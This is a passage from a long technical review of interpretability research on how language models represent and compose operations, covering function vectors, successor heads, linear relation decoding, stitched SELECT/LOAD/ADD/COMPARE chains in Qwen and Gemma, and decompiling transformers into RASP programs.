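Choosing the heads was important. Accuracy without examples reached only 9.5% when the researchers added GPT-J's average residual stream instead. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. On its own, GPT-J almost never continued 'The word "x" means' with the opposite of x, but it did so 55% of the time with the antonym vector.

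The antonym vector is the same whether the prompt contains "hot" or "big", so the rest of the model has to supply the part of the computation that depends on the word. Two of the team's other results are consistent with this. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, although simply making certain words more likely should still work there. And a new vector that matched only the 100 words the antonym vector favours most reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out.

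*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found more support for this in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors (a simpler kind, taken from the whole residual stream) worked best in layers 2 to 8, though the model's own output step could not decode the answer until about layers 28 to 32. The vectors seem to trigger functions that the model already has rather than add new ones, since they worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Forming the past tense succeeded at least 82% of the time in every model, but reversing a word never succeeded more than 39% of the time.

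### Format, fixed vectors and composition

A function reference should work wherever a program uses it. Nadaf found that changing the wording of the prompt usually lowered the vectors' accuracy by less than 10 points on the most successful tasks. But every prompt in that test named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector was reinforcing information already in the prompt.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more drastically. They extracted antonym vectors from open-ended English examples, open-ended French examples and English multiple-choice questions. For the same task, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations ended in "salty". The English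 vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the multiple-choice vector mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

A function vector therefore seems to specify the output format as well as the operation. The researchers also found heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in all three formats. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but they generally had less effect than function vectors when the formats matched. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models.

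Using the same vector for every input also limits what the vector can do. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that examples change the model's state differently for different queries, which a fixed vector can't reproduce. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that injecting such a vector is like giving the model a single example. In its mathematical model, this means the vector can't handle most tasks that pair each input with its own output, and the same limitation appeared in its experiments.

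If vectors select functions, it might be possible to build a new function by adding and subtracting them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words:

```
capital of the last country  =  copy the last item  +  capital of the first country  −  copy the first item
```

| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted for the task | Vector built from three others |
|---|---|---|---|
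| Give the capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Give the plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Give the antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The built vector worked better than giving the model ten examples on three of the eight tasks tested, including capitals, but did poorly on several others. One suggested explanation is that the vector works when separate mechanisms choose an item and transform it. The plural task is a problem for this explanation because it has the same two steps and GPT-J does it well from examples.

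### Parts that carry out the function

For some functions, researchers can describe the step from input to output. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. They asked whether a single matrix could replace everything GPT-J does between the vector for the person and the vector for the answer:

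```
answer vector  ≈  β · W · (subject vector)  +  b
```

W is the average derivative of the model's computation over eight examples. It describes how a small change in the subject's vector changes the answer's vector. The vector b is an offset, and β is a constant that corrects the scale. For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The researchers also used W in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and such edits often succeeded.

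The matrix resembles the step that reads a field from a record, since it did much worse on the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had filled in the record. It also failed on company CEOs, where no linear method tested matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J got 69 of the answers right. The model evidently doesn't handle all relations in the same way. For word forms such as plurals, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix alone did nearly as well as the full formula.

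W summarises the effect of many layers, so no separate part of GPT-J corresponds to it. A successor head is more like a function with a specific location in the model. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". To test a head, they passed single words through the model's first MLP layer, the head's value and output matrices, and the final conversion into words. They counted it as a successor head if it favoured the next item over all others in the sequence for more than half of the words tested.

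The head's input contains features for the last digit of an item's position. "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share one of these features. Replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but they failed for days and letters. The head therefore also uses something else, at least for those sequences.

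Besides finding the next item in a sequence, the head that Gould and colleagues studied most closely also helps to complete acronyms in ordinary text. A head in the small model GPT-2 is narrower. According to *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), it scores 87% on numerals, but given a month, it outputs the next rank, such as "third", rather than the next month.

### Transformations as the unit of analysis

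Successor heads are unusual in having a readable job, and most of a model's transformations take place in MLP layers, where many operations overlap. Anthropic's earlier analysis of 36+59 described those layers with features, each of which adds a fixed vector when active. This gave "ends in 6 + ends in 9" its own feature, separate from "ends in 7 + ends in 9". Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from July 2025, argue that this breaks one operation into many tiny pieces. Their alternative, abbreviated MOLT, replaces an MLP layer with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active at a time:

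```
output = Σ_t  φ( e_t · x − b_t )  ·  ( U_t V_t x )
              how active t is        what t does to x
```

The first factor works like a condition, and the second like the body of a function whose argument is x, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with modular addition, which a rotation can perform. On the previous section's circle of last digits, "add 9" is a rotation of 324 degrees. The same rotation takes 6 to 5 and 7 to 6, so one matrix could replace ten table entries.

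Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs to imitate the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smallest ones were more accurate than feature-based replacements trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a smaller model, MOLTs also matched the original layer's response to small changes in the input more closely than feature-based replacements did. This suggests that transformations describe MLP layers more efficiently than features do.

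The transformations are efficient but can still be hard to interpret. It was usually possible to tell when a matrix was active, for example on Spanish text, but harder to tell what it did. Some matrices seemed redundant, such as a "France" transformation that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. A MOLT is also a separate network trained to copy a layer, so even a readable matrix only suggests what the original layer might do.

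### Steps in a chain of reasoning

The functions so far take one word and return another. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, applied the function vector method to larger steps in problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They mostly studied Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training in reasoning. The method has four steps:

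1. **Cluster.** Record the vector in layer 17 at every token of five solutions by Phi-4-Reasoning, and sort these vectors into 50 groups by similarity.
2. **Label.** Show GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, 50 tokens from each group with the 15 tokens on either side, and ask for a description of at most ten words.
3. **Extract.** Average the outputs of 35 attention heads over all tokens in a group. The researchers chose these heads with Todd and colleagues' method, on simple tasks such as antonyms. They call the result a primitive vector.
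4. **Inject.** Add the vector to the residual stream while Phi-4 solves a problem, and check whether it does more of what the label describes.

GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with the researchers' own. It labeled the group they called "nearest neighbor" as "Selecting best path based on edge weights". But it labeled one of the two groups they called "compare or verify" as "Proposed alternative routes". The researchers had chosen that name because comparisons tended to follow these tokens, which a label based on the tokens themselves can miss. Another automatic sort of 46 groups classed eight as language patterns, such as punctuation, rather than steps of an algorithm.

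The table shows the effect of each vector on the behaviour it should produce. The percentages are relative to Phi-4's usual behaviour, so a 56% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 15.6%. For the two measures of position, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier in the text.

| Vector | Measure | Best layer and strength | Layer 17, strength 1.25 | Rebuilt from its top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
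| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that always go to the closest unvisited city | +56.1% | +0.7% | +21.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Position of the first sum of distances | −86.5% | −85.9% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Position of the final-answer tag | −81.5% | −60.5% | −16.2% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +71.7% |
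| Compare or verify | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +2,458.5% |

The "best" column makes the vectors look more reliable than they are, because the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each effect. At the single setting in the next column, the nearest-neighbour vector did almost nothing, though the researchers report that it works better in slightly earlier layers. Verification words became less common than usual, but most of the other vectors reduced them more.

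### Writing about an operation or performing it

The largest effect in the table is the least convincing, because a vector could make Phi-4 use words like "better" and "compare" without making it compare anything. A vector rebuilt from 100 favoured tokens produced more than twice as many extra comparison words as the original, so vocabulary alone can explain the increase. At the setting where the original vector produced twelve times the usual number of comparison words, the model wrote 95.5% fewer valid routes and delayed or skipped adding up distances. It could still have been comparing routes already in the text, but counting words can't establish whether it was.

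The nearest-neighbour result is better evidence that the model performs the operation. A route follows the rule only if each step goes to the closest remaining city, which the researchers checked against the distances. At its best setting, the nearest-neighbour vector barely changed the number of routes but made more of them follow the rule. To test whether the vectors only promote certain words, the researchers also added each one at the end of the network, where no later layer could act on it. After they subtracted the effect of this late addition, more than half of the nearest-neighbour effect and about half of the route-generation effect remained.

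The other measures fall in between. The test for computing a distance checks for a sum of several numbers, but not whether the total is correct. The final-answer vector made properly formatted answers with valid routes appear 62% earlier, but a valid route need not be short. None of the six measures records whether Phi-4 found a better route.

Lippl and colleagues then took vectors for "return the first node" and "return the last node" from short puzzles about paths and injected them into a different task, just after Phi-4 had written out a route. Each vector made the model mention the matching city, first or last, more often and had no significant effect on mentions of the other. This is good evidence of transfer, because each vector had its own predicted effect.

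Their transfer from mathematics is harder to interpret. Vectors from competition problems in the AIME benchmark, with names such as "solve equation", "verification" and "spatial reasoning", all produced statistically significant increases in both the number of routes and the share that followed the nearest-neighbour rule. But solving an equation does not involve visiting the closest city first, and four vectors with different names had much the same effects. They may simply make Phi-4 reason more thoroughly, since Phi-4-Reasoning also uses the nearest-neighbour rule more often.

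### Applying a function to a whole list

The list tasks that Todd and colleagues used for composition require only one item as output, so they don't test `map`. Their French vector sometimes translated a whole phrase, but the researchers in effect supplied the loop by adding the vector again at every new token.

Each transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so transformers are well suited to mapping a fixed function over a list. This is how every item in the filter experiments could get its category. But training fixes that function, and the model applies it regardless of the prompt's instructions, whereas a programmer's `map` also accepts a function chosen at run time.

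To show that a model applies a function to every item in a list, researchers would have to supply the function in the prompt and find its result at each item's position before the model writes its answer. None of these studies included such a test. The test could succeed only if the function came before the list, for the same reason that models can flag matching items only when the question comes first.

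## Can operations found separately be joined into a working program?

Programs work mostly by passing results from one function to another. For example, a program might look up a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the total with a threshold. A language model that can do each step may still fail at the whole task, because each step has to produce its result in a form the next one can use.

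In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on single facts, such as A → B and B → C, and on some two-step questions that lead from A to C. The models learned all the single facts, but they could use a fact as the second step only if training had already included it in that role. Otherwise, their accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, the lower layers worked out B. But when the models learned single facts, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into a word. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the same facts in the form of internal states, accuracy on the two-step questions rose substantially.

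Chen and colleagues tried to add such a connection from outside the model, without retraining it. They looked for operations in separate tasks, fitted converters between those operations and ran the result as a program.

### Identifying an operation by its effect

The same operation can run in different layers and heads, so its location is a poor way to identify it. Chen and colleagues define an operation by the change it makes to a state:

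```
read( state after )  ≈  O( read( state before ) )
```

The read map reduces the residual stream, at a chosen layer and set of positions, to the few numbers the computation needs. A matching write map sets those numbers in the residual stream and leaves everything else unchanged. The operation O is a rule that predicts the later state from the earlier one. It must hold both for states the model produced itself and for states the researchers write into new prompts.

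Two steps count as the same operation if one rule predicts both as well as two separate rules would. In the test described in the first section, researchers applied this criterion to transformers of known design, which they built with the compiler Tracr. Sharing a rule added no error for steps that performed the same operation and at least 0.27 for all other pairs. A shared rule could fit two different operations by containing a hidden branch, such as "in task A do this, in task B do that", so the researchers also required it to make the same prediction for identical states from both tasks.

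Another set of these transformers rotated and reflected a square. The researchers learned a rule for each movement from networks that made only that movement, then fed the predicted result of one rule into another. This gave the right outcome for ten new combinations from all eight starting orientations. When they reversed the order, the outcome was still right for the four combinations where order doesn't matter and wrong for the six where it does. Rules that only loosely imitated the movements would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

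### SELECT and LOAD

Pretrained models come without a known design, so Chen and colleagues chose a task with an obvious two-step program. The prompt contains a table of people, and the model has to give one field of the first or last record:

```
SELECT( table, "first" )          →  reference to Alice's record
LOAD( table, reference, "job" )   →  "doctor"
```

Two selectors and four fields give eight possible requests. The researchers took Qwen's internal state for each one, removed the labels and tried all 840 ways of arranging the states in a two-by-four grid. They looked for the arrangement in which each state was closest to a sum of one part for its row and one for its column. The best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the runner-up, and it matched the true selectors and fields for all eight states. Qwen therefore represents the choice of record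 and the choice of field almost independently.

The swap in the first section moved a state from a question about Alice's job to one about Bob's city in a different table. This swap tests what the state after SELECT contains.

| If the saved state contains | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| The retrieved value | "doctor", Alice's job in the old table |
| The record and the field | "lawyer", Alice's job in the new table |
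| Only the record | "Lima", Alice's city in the new table |

The answer was "Lima" in every trial on Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B and in 83% of trials on Llama-3.1-8B.

The state might still contain just the name "Alice" rather than a reference to a record. To check, the researchers used tables in which two records had the same name, so the name alone would pick the right one about 50% of the time. The reference picked the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma. Like the order labels in lookbacks, the reference identifies a record without describing it.

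The researchers then replaced the model's steps with the rules they had fitted. The table shows how often the model gave the answer implied by the program after this change.

| Test | Qwen, numbers | Qwen, words | Gemma, words | Llama, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT's rule | 100% | 84.6% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| LOAD's rule | 100% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| LOAD's rule, using the output of SELECT's rule | 99.0% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 59.8% |
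| Baseline for the combined test | 94.5% | 67.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Reference rebuilt in one prompt and used in another | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 60.0% |

The combined test with numbers in Qwen is the least informative, because the baseline, which omits the contribution being tested, already succeeds 94.5% of the time. The Gemma result is much better evidence that the two rules work together. In Llama, the two rules together also succeed far more often than the baseline, but they fail in two cases out of five.

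LOAD's rule also worked on fields not used to fit it. After fitting on birth city, former job, age and weekly hours, it retrieved the current city in 75% of cases, the current job in 60% and the commuting time in 93%, compared with at most 20% for the controls. The rule is therefore more general than a separate rule for each field, though its accuracy varies by field.

### Return maps and casts

For longer programs, Chen and colleagues found two more operations in Qwen and Gemma, ADD from an arithmetic task and COMPARE from a task about which of two quantities is larger. A number that LOAD retrieves and a number that ADD takes as input may have the same value but be represented in different layers and directions of the residual stream. Copying the raw state from one operation to the next didn't work for any pair they connected.

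Compiled programs solve the equivalent problem with calling conventions, and the researchers built a counterpart from two converters:

```
return map:   LOAD's final state                  →  the value to pass on
cast:         that value + ADD's current state    →  a state that ADD can use
```

The return map belongs to the operation that produces a value, and the cast belongs to the one that receives it. The researchers fitted each converter on its own operation's original task and froze it before joining the operations. They did not fit any converter on examples of LOAD followed by ADD. A converter fitted on such examples could have learned to do part of the addition itself.

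| Connection | Through the converters | With the receiver's own input | Raw copy | After changing the passed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD → ADD | 95% | 97% | 0% | 93% |
| LOAD → COMPARE | 84% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| ADD → COMPARE | 89% | 94% | 0% | 80% |

The last column shows how often the output changed as it should for the new value, so the converters pass on specific values rather than a general signal to add or compare.

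Freezing the converters also matters because a good fit on the original task would prove little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any network. In its experiments, such maps came close to a perfect score even on networks with random weights. Success on a new combination without refitting is harder to attribute to the fitting. But the researchers added the converters themselves, and their experiment doesn't show that Qwen contains anything like them.

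### Look up, add, compare

The longest of the new tasks is the sensor check. The model has to find a station's reading (LOAD), apply its correction (ADD) and decide whether the total is above, below or equal to an alert threshold (COMPARE). The researchers ran 150 questions and compared the linked chain with several alternatives:

- In the **oracle**, COMPARE receives the state that the model itself produces for the right comparison.
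- For a **direct** answer, the model reads the whole question and answers in one pass.
- In **text passing**, each step writes its result into the prompt for the next.
- In **chain of thought**, the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers.

| Method | Qwen, unequal | Qwen, equal | Qwen, all | Gemma, unequal | Gemma, equal | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked chain | 100% | 42% | 80.7% | 72% | 100% | 81.3% |
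| Oracle | 100% | 70% | 90.0% | 70% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Direct | 49% | 2% | 33.3% | 39% | 18% | 32.0% |
| Text passing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Chain of thought | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen's direct answers are about as accurate as guessing between "above" and "below" and almost never choosing "equal". The chain is far more accurate, so the intermediate values must be passing from one operation to the next. It is still less accurate than letting the model write out its reasoning, which gives perfect scores in both models.

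The two models make opposite mistakes. Qwen's chain gets every question right when the total and the threshold differ, but only 42% when they are equal. A total of 51 instead of 50 rarely matters if the threshold is 80, but it changes "equal" to "above" if the threshold is 50. Inexact values explain only some of these errors, since the oracle also gets only 70% of these questions right. Gemma gets every question right when the values are equal, but only 72% of the others. It scores almost the same with the oracle and with text passing, so its errors seem to come from the comparison step rather than from passing the values.

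To check that the chain uses all its steps, Chen and colleagues redirected LOAD to a different station. On 143 questions with unequal values, the right answer for the new station differed from both the original answer and the answer without the correction. The chain gave the right answer for the new station every time, so it must have retrieved that station's reading and applied the correction.

Linking operations does not generally improve on the model's own answers. The researchers also built three shorter programs, and in two of them Qwen's direct answers were more accurate than the linked operations. When adding the energy costs of a two-part route, Qwen was correct in 93% of cases answering directly, compared with 71% for the linked operations. For comparing catalogue prices, the figures were 96% and 80%. The linked operations did better only on a production quota, which required adding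 and then comparing, with 83% against 58% for direct answers.

Longer programs accumulate errors. The researchers added more ADD steps to the sensor program and measured its accuracy on unequal values:

| Operations in the program | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked chain | 99.3% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Accuracy with text passing stayed above 99% throughout. Given the right input, each internal step returned exactly the right number only 86% to 94% of the time. At 90% per step, fewer than 40% of the totals would still be exact at the final comparison of a ten-step program. The chain scores 84.7% because a slightly wrong total usually still falls on the correct side of the threshold. Accuracy would fall much more steeply if the task were to output the total itself.

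When a model writes an intermediate result as text, such as "52", it has to choose one number, which removes small errors before the next step. Digital circuits remove noise in a similar way, by restoring each signal to 0 or 1. If the model keeps the result as an internal value instead, that value can keep drifting from step to step.

### Does the model use these connections itself?

The operations could work in the researchers' program without playing any part in the model's ordinary computation. The two purpose-built transformers in the first section differed in this way. Chen and colleagues call a network "mediated" if its later layers read the value that the researchers edit, and "bypass" if those layers read a duplicate.

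To find out which description fits Qwen and Gemma, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one place and had different answers. When they swapped only the small subspace, or set of directions, through which an operation receives its input, the models gave the other prompt's answer 89% to 99% of the time across LOAD, ADD and COMPARE. When the researchers swapped everything at the same place except that subspace, the models gave the other prompt's answer at most 0.6% of the time.

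This is good evidence of native use, because the swapped values came from the model's own runs and the remaining directions could not change the answer alone. But a count of switched answers can hide what those directions do. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the effects of separate parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

```
effect of subspace + effect of the rest  ≈  effect of the whole state
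```

In one of their experiments on film reviews, a single learned direction shifted a small Qwen model's output three times as far as swapping the whole final state did, so the rest of the state must have pushed the output back. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed the training objective from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect of the whole state. The test by Chen and colleagues would give a score near zero whether the rest of the state does nothing or pushes the other way. Comparing the sizes of the effects of the direction, the rest of the state and the whole state would distinguish these cases.

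A swap can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a patch mixes two directions. The first tracks the property of interest but has no effect on later layers, and the second affects later layers but normally varies very little. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the first direction to activate the second.

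In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily learned interventions activate such pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. For the kinds of pathway that drive neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps with a learned direction on a gendered-pronoun task depended mostly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range.

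The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on abnormal activity when the researchers barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal. They designed that search to provoke the problem, and the Qwen and Gemma experiments on LOAD, ADD and COMPARE did not restrict their searches this way. Running the same check on those three operations would still strengthen the case for native use.

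### One interface or several?

*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several operations can read the same compact state. (An API is the interface through which one program makes its functions available to others.) That finding at first seems to contradict the idea that each operation has its own private format, which might be the case if raw states never transfer between operations.

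The researchers save the model's internal state before it sees its next instruction, then try many possible instructions from that state. Suppose two program states both have 5 in a register, so the model gives the same answer when asked for the register's value. If its answers differ after another instruction, the states must differ in something that matters later. The model's answers across all the instructions serve as a fingerprint of the state.

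The researchers then fitted four kinds of compact code to these fingerprints:

| Kind of interface | How it works |
|---|---|
| Shared | All operations read one common code |
| Local | Each operation has its own code |
| Mixture | A switch combines shared and private codes |
| Distributed | The information is spread over many parts, with no central code |

They compared these by description length, which is the length needed to describe the code plus the length needed to correct its predictions on new data. A shorter total means the code captures more of the pattern for its complexity.

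| Model | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.292 | 1.508 | 1.672 | 1.981 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.187 | 1.481 | 1.594 | 1.863 |

The shared code has the shortest description in both models, by 0.216 and 0.294 nats (a unit of information). But it predicts the responses hardly any better than the others. On a scale from 0, for identical responses, to a maximum of 0.69 in nats or 1 in bits, the average error in Qwen is 0.341 for the shared code and 0.343 for the local ones. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the method's penalty for complexity. Errors this large also mean that none of the four codes reproduces the model's responses closely.

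Interventions provide separate evidence that the operations share a code. Blocking the paths through which operations seemed to read this code removed 75% of the effect of a transplanted state, while blocking similar paths elsewhere removed 15%.

To test whether the method can recognise a shared interface, Ma and colleagues built 16 small transformers, four of each kind, and ran the analysis without the labels. It classified 14 correctly. The other two had local interfaces, but one was classified as "mixture" and the other as "shared". The test was mainly meant to measure how often the method wrongly classifies a network as "shared". This happened with one of the 12 networks of the other kinds, or 8.3%, which is above the researchers' tolerance of 5%.

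With only 12 networks, a single mistake exceeds the tolerance. Even a perfect result would have been compatible with a true error rate of about 20%, so the test is too small to show that the method meets its own standard. The type of error also matters, because the method struggled to identify local networks, and local was the closest competitor to shared in both language models.

The shared interface may be consistent with the failed raw copies in Qwen and Gemma. Ma and colleagues tested whether several operations can read one state in the same place, and their shared code lets each operation interpret it differently. Chen and colleagues used a different task and tried to move a result from the end of one operation to the start of another. Many operations in a model could read the same state and still write their results in different formats.

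### Who runs the program

In the sensor experiment, the researchers' software does much of what a program's runtime would normally do. It places the inputs, starts LOAD, converts the result, starts ADD, converts that result and starts COMPARE. The model carries out each operation, but it doesn't run the whole program in one pass.

Chen and colleagues automated one part of this work by asking Qwen to write the program. They gave it four versions of the sensor task, each needing a different program, and rejected any program that contained an intermediate result or the answer. Qwen wrote the right program for all 400 questions, compared with 98 when the researchers removed the question, about what guessing among the four would give. Software then ran the programs and got all four versions right for 99% of the sets of questions. At least for this family of tasks, a person no longer has to choose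 and connect the operations, but the software still has to call each one separately.

The method nevertheless goes further than combining function vectors, because in the sensor chain a number passes from one operation to another without being written out. When Lippl and colleagues add function vectors together, they make certain steps more likely in the model's written reasoning, and the text carries any results from one step to the next.

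In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested whether models chain such operations unaided in a single pass by counting how often they failed at a two-step task after getting each step right on its own. The failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Even when models succeeded, they did not always follow the expected steps. When Llama 3 (3B) translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its middle layers, but no trace of a film's director appeared when it gave the director's birth year.

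The ability may need large models and a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions about birth years on models trained from scratch. Only those with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or word pieces) of training text reached about 50% accuracy, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. More capable models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning when the prompt included filler text. On four-step questions it was close to chance.

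A later post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, describes OpenAI's model as a big improvement. It suggests that looping, in which a model sends its internal state through the same layers again, could make this kind of reasoning easier. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results with small transformers. The looped version they trained could use any fact as the second step, because the layers that had learned the single facts received the intermediate result as a new input.

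## Can a trained model be translated into a readable program?

In the sensor experiment, researchers chose the operations and their software ran them in order. A more ambitious goal is to recover the whole program from a trained model's weights, with nothing added. This requires a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

### A language that mirrors attention

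Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every variable in RASP holds one value for each token position, much like the residual stream. Elementwise operations change each position's value separately, as an MLP layer does. To move information between positions, a program uses two operations that together do the work of an attention head:

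- `select` compares every position's query with every position's key and records which pairs pass a test.
- `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions.

Weiss and colleagues compare `select` to a filter and `aggregate` to a reduce. This program reverses a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the keys are the positions 0, 1 and 2, and the queries are 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 therefore selects position 2, and so on:

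```
              h   e   y       result
position 0    –   –   yes     y
position 1    –   yes –       e
position 2    yes –   –       h
```

Each position selects only one other, so there is nothing to average, and the output is "yeh". (A decoder-only model can't look ahead like this, so it would have to read the whole word and then write the reversed version after it.)

Like a transformer, RASP has no open-ended loops, but its attention either selects a position or doesn't. Weiss and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn a RASP solution. They trained one to count how many different tokens occur equally often, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns that resembled the program's. But they had trained its attention to match the program, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn by itself.

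### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler that produced the networks of known design in earlier sections, turns RASP programs into transformer weights (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). It first lists the program's operations and works out every value each variable could take. It then converts each elementwise operation into an MLP layer, often a lookup table, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. Finally, it arranges these parts in layers and reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.

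One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the output. Anyone who knows this layout can read the program's variables from the stream.

Ordinary training does not reserve directions for particular variables. When Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary variables and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions. A trained model also may not be running a short program.

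In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) avoided these problems by training a second model to turn the weights Tracr produces back into RASP. The model recovered the exact program in over 30% of tests, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. Those weights were compiled from programs, so the result leaves open whether trained models contain programs to recover.

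### Expanding a model and cutting it down

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for models trained in the normal way. They first rewrite the model as an equivalent program in a version of RASP called D-RASP, which uses the same softmax weights as real attention. In the first layer, the stream at each position is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position, so a head's attention score splits into four parts:

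```
score(i, j) = (token_i + pos_i) · M · (token_j + pos_j)

            = token_i · M · token_j   +   token_i · M · pos_j
            + pos_i · M · token_j     +   pos_i · M · pos_j
```

M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each part becomes one `select` line with its own table of numbers. Unlike the original matrices, the table for the first part has a labeled row and column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a".

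Later layers read the outputs of earlier ones, so the number of parts multiplies. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a model with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, while a model with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The next step removes every line the model doesn't need. Each connection gets a trainable switch, like the masks in the search for filter heads, and the training penalises both open switches and changes in the model's output. A closed switch replaces the connection's information with a constant. The researchers prune in stages, starting with whole components, to avoid writing out all 16 million lines. Both models for the most frequent character shrink to equivalent three-line programs, which count how often each character has appeared and use the counts directly as logits.

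Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining table with a named operation, or primitive, from a prepared library, such as "the key equals the query". The researchers then measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same predictions as the model at every scored position. An input counts as a mismatch even if the program is right and the model is wrong. They count a model as decompiled if some program reaches 90% match accuracy.

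### Two recovered programs

One model with two layers learned to copy a list in which no token repeats. Its program looks like this, with the variables renamed and the special handling of markers left out:

```
s1         = select(query = position, key = position, key == query − 1)
previous   = aggregate(s1, token)
s2         = select(query = token, key = previous, key == query)
next       = aggregate(s2, token)
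prediction = softmax(next + a constant that favours the end marker)
```

Suppose the model is copying "c a t" and has just written the first "c":

```
token:      start    c        a    t    separator    c
previous:            start    c    a    t            separator
```

The current token is "c". The program looks for "c" in the second row, finds it under "a", and writes "a". Induction heads use the same method. The library already contained both tests in this program, but the same patterns were visible when the researchers only simplified and rounded the learned tables, without using the library. This suggests that the library did not force the interpretation.

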